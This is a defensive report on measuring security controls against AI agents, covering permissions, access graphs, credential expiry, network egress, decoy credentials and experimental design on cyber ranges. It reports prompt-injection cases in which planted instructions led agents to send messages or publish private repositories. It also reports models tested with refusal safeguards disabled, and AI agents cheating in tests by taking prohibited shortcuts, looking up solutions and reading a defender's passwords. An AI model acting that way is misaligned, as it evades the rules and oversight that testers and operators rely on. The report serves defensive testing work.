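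A task may have more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that about 30 to 33 percent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data, have several minimal sets, each allowing different operations. Microsoft's own scale does not determine which set to choose, because it gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355. The written test should therefore name the set the defender chose.

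Once that set is on paper, the tester can try calls outside it. Sharma and colleagues did this for 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In one task, an agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a rent payment. The test offers the control that update, but also a change to a different payment, a needless balance check and other calls the task does not require. In all, the researchers generated 10,471 tests and calculated

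leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls tested

The weights run from 1 for a reversible action, such as reading the user's own calendar, to 27 for an irreversible one that moves money or affects other people. Leakage was 36 percent with a list that allowed the right tools but did not restrict how the agent used them, and 0.2 percent with a list that also specified the exact account, file or amount. The second list was based on the known solutions, which a real defender would not have, but the comparison shows how little a permission such as "may update payments" restricts. The study also reports the share of needed calls that a control allows, because a control that refuses everything has no leakage.

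### What an identity can reach through other identities

An access graph shows what an identity could do by acting as another identity, which a list of its own permissions leaves out. The graph's nodes are identities and resources, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can use or take over the second. *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) describes Principal Mapper, a program for querying access in Amazon's cloud. It follows chains in which one identity obtains another's credentials.

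The calculation starts with a set R that contains only the identity under test:

R₀ = {starting identity}

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every node that an arrow from Rₖ leads to

It stops when a round adds nothing new.

Suppose the file-converting server has no database credential of its own this time. The graph has three identities (the converter's account, a deployment account and a backup account) and three resources (upload storage, the customer database and payroll). There are five permissions:

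- The converter can read and write upload storage.
- The converter can read a settings file that contains the deployment account's key.
- The deployment account can run jobs on the backup machine, and so can act as the backup account.
- The backup account can read the customer database.
- The backup account can read payroll.

An agent on the converter reaches upload storage and the deployment account in the first round, the backup account in the second, and the customer database and payroll in the third. The converter has no direct permission on the customer database or payroll, so a review of only its own permissions would miss them. The next table shows how many other nodes each identity can reach, and what happens when the defender removes one permission.

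| Starting identity | All five permissions | Without the converter's access to the settings file | Without the deployment account's access to the backup machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Deployment account | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup account | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Either change keeps an agent on the converter away from the customer database and payroll. Removing access to the settings file is probably less disruptive, because a file converter has no obvious need for a deployment key. The other change also protects against an agent that starts with the deployment account, but it may break the company's scheduled deployments. Removing the backup account's access to payroll would only reduce the converter's reach from 5 to 4.

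Some tools look only for routes to an administrator. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS identity and access management* calls an identity risky if it is not an administrator but has a path to one. None of the three identities in this example is an administrator, so a tool using that definition would miss the route to payroll.

Drawing the arrows correctly is the hard part. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a study of cloud security investigations, notes that no single place records who can access what, so investigators have to compute it. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free program that combines the relevant policies before drawing an arrow. In one example, a role's own policy lets it hand a powerful role to a new function, but a separate policy that caps the role's permissions leaves this one out, so it has no effect. A graph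 built from the first policy alone would show a route that an agent could not use.

Other conditions, such as whether a user has passed multi-factor authentication, are unknown until someone makes a real request. AWSHound treats these as favouring the attacker, so its paths are candidates that a tester still has to try. It can also miss routes, because it does not collect some data, such as the contents of functions' environment settings, and so would not find a password left there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a database password in a similar place. Testers should look for working credentials in everything an identity can read, and add an arrow for each one they find.

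Some actions need two permissions. If one agent holds the first and another holds the second, the group can reach things that neither agent could reach alone. This can't happen when every action needs only one permission. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that applying least privilege to each agent does not fully describe this exposure. For agents that can exchange messages or files, the tester should run the calculation again as though one identity held all their permissions.

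### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's enterprise guide compares agent deployments by three measures. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after controls. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

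The guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent's reachable surface is broad, because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If a person has to approve each message, the agent cannot send any on its own. But it has already read the records and might disclose them by another permitted route, so disclosure is still within the blast radius.

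OpenAI does not give a formula for any of these. The access graph shows much of the reachable surface, and the tests in this section show how much the defender can subtract from that surface to get the effective blast radius. A control should reduce the estimate only if it has passed its test. In the example above, a working egress rule would make it harder to send payroll data out of the company, but an agent on the converter could still copy the data into upload storage, where more people may be able to read it.

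*SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes a simpler approach that defines an identity's blast radius as the set of resources it can access. Counting those resources is useful for checking whether a change helped, but it treats payroll and a folder of test images as equal. Sharma and colleagues improve on this by using weights, but they give the lowest weight to reading the user's own data because a read is reversible. Disclosure may be irreversible, so a defender concerned about secrecy should give reads of sensitive data a much higher weight.

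### Read-only credentials

Testers should try to add, change and delete a dummy record, and to change who has access, through every interface that accepts the credential. A database may have a command line, a web console, a programming interface, an import tool and a connector for AI agents, and each may check permissions differently. Testers should then check the data through a separate account, because an interface can return an error after making the change.

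*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) describes a production database of about 42 million software code entries that AI agents query through dozens of tools. The tools connect through a shared session that does not enforce each user's permissions, so any authenticated session can write to the database. Testing the read-only tools would not reveal this write access.

A credential that passes all these tests can still let an agent copy private data. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They note that a token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. A tester therefore has to check which resources a read-only credential can reach, as well as which actions it allows.

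Read access can also lead to write access. In the small graph, the converter has only read access to the settings file, but the file contains a key that lets anyone who holds it run jobs. The test should therefore search for secrets in everything the credential can open, including logs, backups and old versions of files. The test fails if it finds a secret that works elsewhere, even if every attempted write was refused.

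### Expiry, revocation and sharing

To test credential expiry, the tester opens a session, waits until the credential expires, then makes a request in that session and tries to open a new one. A service that checks the expiry date only at sign-in will refuse the new session but keep serving the old one. The tester should also check whether the agent can renew its own credential without limit, because it could then use a one-hour token to keep access indefinitely.

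*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) measures how long an agent keeps permissions it does not need. At each step of a task, it counts the permissions the agent can use but does not need, then adds up the counts. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, using one permission for each. If it has all three throughout, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is 0.

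The researchers also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, through a simulated email task containing a planted instruction to send a second message. The agent sent that message in all nine runs where it kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission expired after use. It finished its legitimate work in every run. The test covered only one task and one model, and the software had each step's requirements in advance, so the result is a best case for well-timed expiry.

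Revocation must be tested while a job is running, so the tester starts a long one, revokes the credential and records when any service last accepts a request. Suppose a company's central service issues tokens that last 15 minutes, and other systems exchange these for sessions that last an hour. Disabling the central service stops new tokens at once, but an agent that has just received a token could exchange it right before it expires and keep working for up to 75 minutes in total. To stop the agent sooner, responders must also be able to end its sessions, and the test will show whether they can.

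To test whether agents share credentials, the tester presents one agent's token from another agent's environment, and the system should refuse it. Separate account names are weak evidence of separate access if all the agents use the same key or one parent identity controls them. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises a single identity blueprint in Microsoft's Entra system may inherit every agent identity beneath it. Testers should include the parent in the access graph with an arrow to each child. They should also revoke one agent's credential and confirm that the other agents keep working. If the others stop, responders may hesitate to revoke that credential during a real incident.

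### Direct and indirect network routes

To test a firewall, the tester usually starts by trying to connect directly from a machine in one network segment to machines in another, using every common type of traffic, then repeats the test in the opposite direction. KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 11.3.4*, which explains an earlier version of the payment card industry's security rules, quotes guidance to test from outside the company's network and from a point inside it but just outside the protected segment. The inside test more closely matches the position of an agent that already has a foothold.

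Passing this test isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't rule out indirect routes. Suppose the converter tries 200 forbidden addresses and the firewall refuses all of them. The converter can still reach its six approved destinations, and any of these might pass data on or accept instructions from somewhere else. The firewall won't block an indirect route made up of connections it permits. The egress rule in run 14 of the ledger example would have passed a direct test 49 times in a row.

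The tester can test indirect routes by using a harmless marker, such as a unique line of text, and checking whether it arrives somewhere it should not.

| Route | What to check | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror (an internal copy of public software) | Whether a machine that should only download packages can store the marker there, or make the mirror contact an outside address | Both attempts fail |
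| Proxy (a server that forwards requests) | Whether the list of approved destinations applies to the place a request finally reaches | The proxy refuses every unapproved final destination |
| Shared storage | Whether a machine in one segment can leave the marker where a machine in another will read it | The second machine cannot read it, unless the policy approves the exchange |
| Cloud management service | Whether an identity in one segment can run a harmless command on a machine in another | The service refuses the command |
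| Chat, email and code repositories | Whether an agent can put the marker in something that outsiders can read | The marker does not leave, or a person has to approve it |

Package mirrors deserve particular attention because almost every coding agent needs one, and in the July 2026 incident a package service gave OpenAI's agents a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. The security company Carson & SAINT concluded from the incident that assessors should check both which systems an agent is supposed to reach and whether it can communicate through unintended channels.

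Cloud management services are easy to overlook because they do not use the route that a firewall test examines. SpecterOps describes permissions in Amazon's cloud that let an identity run commands on a machine without the usual remote login. A tester could find remote login closed on every machine and wrongly conclude that nobody outside the segment can control them. AWSHound would show the management permissions, but it does not model firewall rules or network routes, so a tester also needs network information, ideally in one graph with arrows for both permissions and permitted connections.

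The tester needs logs from the intermediate service and a check for the marker at the destination to judge an indirect test, because the firewall log will show only approved connections. If the marker arrives and no log shows how, both the boundary and the monitoring have failed.

### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of attacks by the company's own red team on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When the testers could exploit an agent, they usually found some of the same four problems: unauthorised people could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited its outbound connections, or it had access to plain-text secrets. Unauthorised use was the most common problem. Several agents held individual users' credentials but would respond to anyone on the internal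 network.

NVIDIA says that agents which did not respond to unauthorised users were "significantly harder to test". Since the testers were trying to get in, this is good evidence that the control hinders attackers. It is much weaker evidence about the agents' other defences, which the testers may never have reached. A company should therefore repeat its tests from an authorised user's account, which an attacker could steal.

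Limits on outbound connections also helped. Where these were strict, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. But they could often still get credentials by persuading the agent to reveal them in the chat. A ledger would list the direct connections as blocked by the egress rule and the chat as the way around it. NVIDIA's remedy is to keep secrets where the agent cannot read them.

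NVIDIA's testers found that safety instructions to a model, and second models that check its actions, failed routinely. NVIDIA, which makes a sandbox itself, recommends relying first on controls outside the model, such as sandboxes and network rules. It does not say how many agents it tested or how often each control stopped an attack, so its findings are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating block rates. The tests also involved people manipulating deployed agents, and an autonomous agent attacking the same systems might try many more approaches.

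### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that no legitimate program uses. The defender leaves it where an intruder is likely to look and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert can reveal an attack early, especially if the agent tries every credential it finds, but it does not prevent the attack.

Suppose an agent finds 20 credentials, two of which are decoys, and tries five at random. The probability that it uses at least one decoy is

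1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16) = 0.45

An agent that tries all 20 credentials is certain to use a decoy, but a real credential may give it the access it needs first. The estimate also assumes that the agent cannot recognise a decoy. An agent that reads a credential's name and surroundings before using it may avoid one with an implausible name or no sign of past use.

The tester should use the decoy from an ordinary machine without warning the staff on call, then time how long a person takes to respond. The decoy must not open anything real. The tester should also run the company's own security scanners to check whether they try the decoy and set off false alarms, which would teach staff to ignore it. If a decoy raises no alarm during an attack exercise, the tester should record it in the ledger as "never reached" unless there is evidence that the agent tried it.

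### When to test again

The payment card industry requires service providers to test segmentation at least every six months and after any change to it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025), the tests must cover every segmentation method in use, and the tester must be organisationally independent. These rules protect card data, and they are also a reasonable minimum for other boundaries.

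The requirement to test after changes is probably more valuable than the six-month limit. If tests are six months apart and a fault can appear at any time, it will last three months on average before the next test finds it. With weekly tests, the average is three and a half days. Direct connection tests and attempted writes are easy to automate and can run every night. Indirect routes take more work to test, so a defender might test them after any change to a firewall rule, a shared service, an account's permissions or an agent's tools.

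OpenAI recommends reviewing new capabilities in combination as well as separately. For example, a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but not when one agent has both. Permissions can also drift over time. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studied a large organisation on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found persistent patterns of escalating privilege that a check at a single moment could not detect. Defenders should keep the access graph from each test so that they can compare the graphs over time.

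### What restrictions cost

Every one of these controls will sometimes refuse legitimate work, and testers should measure this too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a least-privilege system needs measures of false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as attack prevention. The basic measure is

false refusal rate = legitimate actions refused ÷ legitimate actions attempted

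Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can keep an agent from finishing long tasks. If a control wrongly refuses 1 percent of actions and any refusal ends the task, the agent will finish only about 82 percent (0.99²⁰) of tasks that need 20 actions.

Sharma and colleagues compared how many of their 97 tasks agents completed with and without each defence. Depending on the defence, the completion rate fell by between 0 and 46 percentage points. With the same model making the decisions, two systems called Progent and AC4A had leakages of 10 and 11 percent, which are too close to rank them. But agents completed 88 percent of tasks under Progent, the same as without it, and only 51 percent under AC4A, down from 86 percent. More security does not always make agents less useful, so defenders should compare several products on both measures before accepting a loss of usefulness.

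The costs of ordinary controls vary, so each needs its own measure.

| Restriction | Likely cost | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Tasks fail or wait for someone to grant access | Task completion and requests for more access |
| Read-only credentials | A person has to make the change that the agent proposes | Time from proposal to completed change |
| Short expiry | Long jobs stop halfway | Jobs that fail at renewal |
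| Separate credentials | Staff have more keys to issue and replace | Staff hours and failed replacements |
| Segmentation and egress control | Updates, packages or legitimate data cannot get through | Approved work blocked and time to add an exception |
| Limits on who can use an agent | Some employees have to ask a colleague or wait for access | Requests refused and later approved |
| Decoy credentials | Staff investigate false alarms | False alarms a month |

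Human approval can avoid some wrongful refusals, but it takes people's time. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) draws on a year of running a Microsoft agent that works on live cloud systems. Mehta and Agarwal would keep human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but they argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

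Frequent requests may also make approval less reliable. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that the users were careless. To check whether users are careless, a tester can add requests to their ordinary work that are harmless but clearly break the policy, and count how many they approve.

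A restriction can also reduce security if people work around it. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with less oversight. After tightening a permission, the defender should check for new personal keys, unregistered agents and emergency exceptions, as well as complaints. If an employee moves a blocked task to a private account, it will no longer appear in the company's refusal logs, so the false refusal rate will seem to fall.

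## Comparing controls by switching them on and off

Even a control with a perfect block rate may not change how an attack ends. To find out whether it does, a defender can run the whole attack many times on a cyber range, with the control on in some runs and off in the others. If nothing else differs between the two groups, a consistent difference in their results must come from the control.

### Keeping everything else the same

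Suppose a company wants to know what an egress rule adds to its defences. In every run, the same model starts on the file-converting server with the same account. It has eight hours and a fixed spending limit to send the customer records to an outside machine. The tester changes only the egress rule, uses a harmless connection to check that the rule is on or off as intended, and counts the runs in which the records get out.

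Testers should choose at random which runs have the control switched on. If they do all the runs without it first and then switch it on, they will mistake anything else that changed in the meantime for an effect of the control. Such changes can be large. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) of Horizon3.ai ran an automated attacking tool that their company sells against eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, an endpoint protection product that detects and blocks attacks on individual machines. In an attack on 18 May, the product blocked 111 actions by accounts it had selected for containment. Two days later, in the same lab and with the same settings, it blocked 991. Someone who had switched on a new control on 19 May could easily have credited it with the ninefold increase.

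Randomising within pairs helps further. If each day has one run with the rule and one without, in random order, a gradual change affects both groups about equally.

The range also has to return to the same state before every run. In early trials by Prinos and Brush, alerts left over from one attack made Defender treat the machines as high-risk, so it cut off the next attacks almost at once and several runs in a row produced hardly any data. Restoring the machines did not solve this, because the alerts were stored in Microsoft's cloud. A full reset has to remove the agent's notes and any accounts it created, too. In the AI Security Institute's July test, later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

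Testers should decide in advance which runs to exclude. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 8 of 10 runs by one model on a training network ended early because of dropped connections or faulty tools. Counting such runs as successful defences would make any control look more effective than it is. But excluding them can mislead if the control caused the fault, for example by cutting the agent off from its own model, so it is safest to report the result both ways.

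### How many runs are enough?

Ten runs with a control and ten without may sound like plenty when each takes hours. Suppose the agent succeeds in 3 of the 10 runs without the control and in none of the 10 with it. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the control did nothing, the three successes could have fallen in any of the 20 runs, and the probability that all three fell in the group without the control is

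C(10,3) ÷ C(20,3) = 120 ÷ 1,140 = 0.105

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The opposite result, with all three successes in the other group, is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.21. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

The ten runs without a success are also weaker evidence than they look. If the agent's true success rate against the control is p, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time could therefore plausibly fail all ten runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent, a tester needs 59 runs without a success, and to show that it is below 1 percent, 299.

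Before starting, the tester can estimate how many runs each group needs:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the tester expects without and with the control, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

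| Success rate without the control | Success rate with it | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10 |
| 60% | 30% | 42 |
| 30% | 10% | 62 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

These figures are approximate, and Fisher's test needs somewhat more runs, about 72 in each group for the third row. The tester also has to stick to the planned number of runs, because checking after every run and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 will make ineffective controls look effective far too often.

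The table shows that a weak attacker is poorly suited to measuring controls. If the agent usually fails even with a control switched off, it takes hundreds of runs to detect that control's effect.

### Testing two controls together

A factorial design tests every combination of several controls. Two controls require four groups of runs: neither control on, only the first, only the second, and both. The next table gives three invented sets of results for an egress rule and a limit on shared storage.

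| Agent's success rate with neither | Egress rule only | Storage limit only | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% | Each halves the success rate, whether or not the other is on |
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | They duplicate each other |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | Each needs the other |

The last pattern occurs when the records can leave by two routes and each control closes only one of them. A tester who starts with an undefended network and tries the controls one at a time will conclude that both are useless. Starting with both controls on and removing one at a time fails in the second pattern, because removing either makes no difference while the other remains. Running all four groups avoids both mistakes.

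Testing both controls in one experiment also saves runs. With 31 runs in each of the four groups, 124 in total, each control is on in 62 runs and off in 62. Two separate experiments of that size would need 248 runs. The saving applies to measuring each control's average effect. Detecting an interaction between the controls takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the tester has to compare one difference with another.

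The number of combinations doubles with each added control, so testing every combination of five controls takes 32 groups. Prinos and Brush note that Defender has more than 100 basic settings, which gives over 10³⁰ combinations even if each setting can only be on or off. Testers therefore have to choose a few controls they have reason to think affect each other, such as two that guard different routes to the same data.

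### Few tests vary ordinary controls

Few published experiments switch an ordinary control on and off while an AI agent attacks. There is a little evidence on permissions, network rules and endpoint protection, but none of it gives a reliable estimate of how often a control stops an adaptive intruder.

The clearest result on permissions comes from Yu and colleagues' email test of expiring permissions. The difference between nine out of nine runs and none out of three has a p-value of 0.005, so twelve runs can be enough to detect a total effect. However, the agent in that test was following a planted instruction and was not an intruder looking for another way in.

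*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of this kind for network rules. The researchers built three company networks in an emulator running real firewall, router and switch software, and ran four scripted attacks on them, including ransomware and data theft. AI agents proposed changes such as firewall rules and restrictions on individual machines. The researchers ran the same attack before and after each change, restoring the network in between, and checked whether the compromised machine could still reach an internal address and a website. With the best set-up, 46.7 percent of the proposed changes reduced the number of successful attack steps and passed both checks.

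Frydman and colleagues also added successful changes cumulatively. The reduction in attack steps levelled off at 52 percent by the fourth change. Later controls may have duplicated earlier ones, or none of the proposed changes may have been able to block the remaining steps. A control added fifth can also look useless only because an earlier one already blocks the same steps. A factorial design would separate these explanations.

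The scripted attacker never changes its plan, so the before-and-after comparisons are precise, but they don't show whether an attacker could find a way around a control. The results are therefore closer to a block rate than to a stop rate, and an agent that adapts would probably do better against the same controls.

The Defender experiment used an attacker that chose its own steps. Two AI models picked protective rules to switch on, and Prinos and Brush attacked the lab again after each change. In the 16 attacks that followed a change, the product recorded 4,758 blocks, but only 51, about 1 percent, came from rules the models had chosen. The rest came from an automated layer that runs by default and determines what to block separately from those rules. Defender logs blocks from some rules at most once an hour for each process, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a company that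 switched on a rule and then counted all the product's blocks would credit the rule with blocks made by the automated layer.

Repeated attacks also gave very different results. In one pair of trials, both models ended up with the same three rules switched on, but Defender prevented 10.3 percent of the recorded events in one final attack and none in the other. One final attack per trial is too few to show what the rules contributed. The experiment is much more useful for learning how to run such tests than for judging whether endpoint protection works.

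### AI defenders on small networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares attacks with and without a defence, but the defence is another AI agent that changes the network during the attack. The researchers used two networks, one with 6 machines in 3 subnets (separate parts of a network) and one with 30 machines in 4. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked for up to 60 minutes, trying to collect flags, which are pieces of text hidden on the machines to prove that an attacker got there.

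They tried three strategies: one defending agent on a single important machine, a separate agent on every machine, and one central agent with full control of all machines. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender and the second is for alias2-mini, a smaller model from the company that led the study.

| Network | Defender's position | Flags captured | Minutes to first capture |
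|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 | 29 |
| | One web server | 4 of 6 | 53 or 38 |
| | Every machine | 0 of 6 | No capture |
| | Central | 0 of 6 | No capture |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 | 22 |
| | One web server | 18 of 30 | 34 or 47 |
| | One database machine | 20 of 30 | 26 or 51 |
| | One employee's machine | 21 or 20 of 30 | 23 or 32 |
| | Every machine | 0 of 30 | No capture |
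| | Central | 0 of 30 | No capture |

When an agent defended the database machine, the attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as with no defence, so the agent protected none. The study reports that it protected 33 percent, but that figure counts 10 flags the attacker had never reached. The agent on the web server protected two flags, or 10 percent of those the attacker could otherwise take. It had little chance of doing better, because nine other web servers had the same weakness.

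On the larger network, the agents that earned perfect scores by protecting every flag had set the firewalls to drop traffic by default. This made every server unreachable, so it protected the flags no better than disconnecting the machines would have. The experiment had no ordinary users whose work could fail, so the scores do not reflect the loss of service.

The paper gives one result for each combination and doesn't report repeats. Even so, the attacker captured flags in both undefended runs and in none of the eight runs with defending agents on every machine or in central control, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The differences between defending one machine and defending another could easily be noise. The thirty flags are also not independent observations, because one weakness or one stolen key can open ten machines.

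The time limit also affects the scores. On the smaller network, the attacker took 29 minutes to capture its first flag with no defences in place, so a defence that delayed the capture by 32 minutes would get the same score as one that stopped the attacker permanently.

A defending agent may restrict remote logins, rewrite firewall rules and remove privileges within a few minutes. The results show only the combined effect of these changes, so they cannot be used to estimate the value of network segmentation or any other single control. An experiment could estimate that value by making one of these changes beforehand and leaving out the defending agent.

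In the same study's military network, the attacker had much more time without a defender than with one. Without a defender, it compromised the whole network in about 48 hours, spread over five sessions. With a defender, it compromised none of the 15 machines, but those sessions lasted only 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. The first undefended session lasted 4 hours 10 minutes and reached only three machines, so over a similar amount of time the difference is three machines against none, much smaller than the full results suggest.

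In the shorter defended session, the defending agent never detected the attack, and its firewall rules protected only its own machine. The researchers credit strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, both already in place, with holding off the attacker. That is encouraging for ordinary controls, but they may have delayed the attacker more than stopped it, since an attacker eventually beat the same network when no agent was defending it.

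### When the network decides the result

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 attacks, 10 on an enterprise network and 10 on a military one, in which Claude Opus 4.6 imitated one of five known hacking groups. In each run, one of two AI models defended the network. The attacker succeeded in every run on the enterprise network and in none on the military network, regardless of which group it imitated or which model defended.

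A split of 10 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.00001, so the networks differed in how hard they were to attack. But they differed in layout, passwords and much else, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. It also cannot show how much the defenders helped, because every run included them. The defenders may even have done some harm, since in 8 of the 10 enterprise runs the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing the machines.

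The results of an earlier competition depended heavily on how a successful defence was defined. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent. The teams had identical machines, and for 15 minutes each had to protect its own while trying to break into the other's. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models.

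| Outcome | Share of the 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a weakness and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 15.2% |

Defence looks much easier than attack if it only means fixing something (p = 0.02), but the advantage disappears once services have to stay up. Attackers succeeded 28.3 percent of the time, and defenders fixed something while keeping services up 23.9 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that attack and defence are equally easy, because the data are consistent with anything from a lead of about 22 percentage points for attackers to one of about 14 for defenders. The calculation also treats the 46 entries as independent, although the two teams in each match were fighting each other. A test of a control should count a run as a success only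 if the attack failed and legitimate services kept working.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges to measure what models can do. Its experiments change the model and keep the network the same, while a test of controls requires the reverse. The results still show how strong an attacker a control must now stop.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines in 4 subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it is not penalized for setting off alerts. According to AISI, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10,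 a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.37). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the attack.

AISI has since built a much harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also describes a hardened company network.

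GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent under these conditions, with 95 percent confidence. The conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse hacking requests, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 reports that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore shows that Zero Energy's preventive controls were not enough on their own, but not what they would have achieved if alerts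 had reached people who could respond, or which of them delayed the agent most. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Repeating the test with individual controls removed or added would give those organisations a better idea of where to start.

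Such a test has become much more practical. If an agent succeeds in all 12 runs without an extra control, 7 or fewer successes in 12 runs with it would be a statistically significant drop. A control that halved the agent's success rate would produce a drop that large about 81 percent of the time. Twenty-four runs at $50 each would cost $1,200. Slower runs would cost more, and building and resetting the range would probably cost more than the runs.

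### What carries over to a real network

The effect of a control depends heavily on how many other routes lead to the objective, which the designer of a range usually decides. If a range has one planted path, any control on that path stops every attack. If it has ten identical web servers, protecting one of them has almost no effect, as happened in the 30-machine network. A real company's network is likely to have routes that nobody planned. Zero Energy is more realistic in this respect because its designers did not plant a path.

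The weaknesses planted in a test network also affect which controls look valuable. On the enterprise and military networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (about 20 and 15 machines), attackers got in and moved around almost entirely with default, reused or stolen passwords. Better credential controls would look excellent there and faster patching nearly useless, but the result could be reversed on a network with good passwords and old software.

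A range without ordinary users leaves out the disruption a control causes them and some of the difficulty of making it work. Prinos and Brush excluded web filtering because nobody was browsing the web in their lab. They also treated a warning that users can click through as a block, since there was nobody to click. Intrusions are also easier to detect when there is little legitimate activity to hide in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that its attackers were noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and that this probably makes its defenders look better at detection than they are.

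A model's refusal to attack can be mistaken for a successful defence. AISI found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused individual hacking tasks, though retrying a few times got round this. Random assignment spreads refusals across both groups, but they still make a control's effect harder to detect. If the agent refuses to start in a fifth of all runs, success rates of 30 and 10 percent fall to 24 and 8 percent, and the number of runs needed in each group rises from 62 to 82. Testers should record refusals separately, and an organisation worried about attackers who remove safeguards should test with a model that doesn't refuse.

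Limiting the agent's budget can also make a control look stronger than it is. Testers can measure this effect by giving some runs several times the usual budget and plotting the agent's success against time and money spent.

Agents can also succeed without encountering the control. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of AISI tests tried prohibited shortcuts or workarounds. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one attacker looked up published solutions, and another read the defending agent's instructions, including its passwords, on a machine they shared. Such a run provides little evidence about the control under test. Someone who does not know which group the run belongs to should read the transcript and decide whether to count it.

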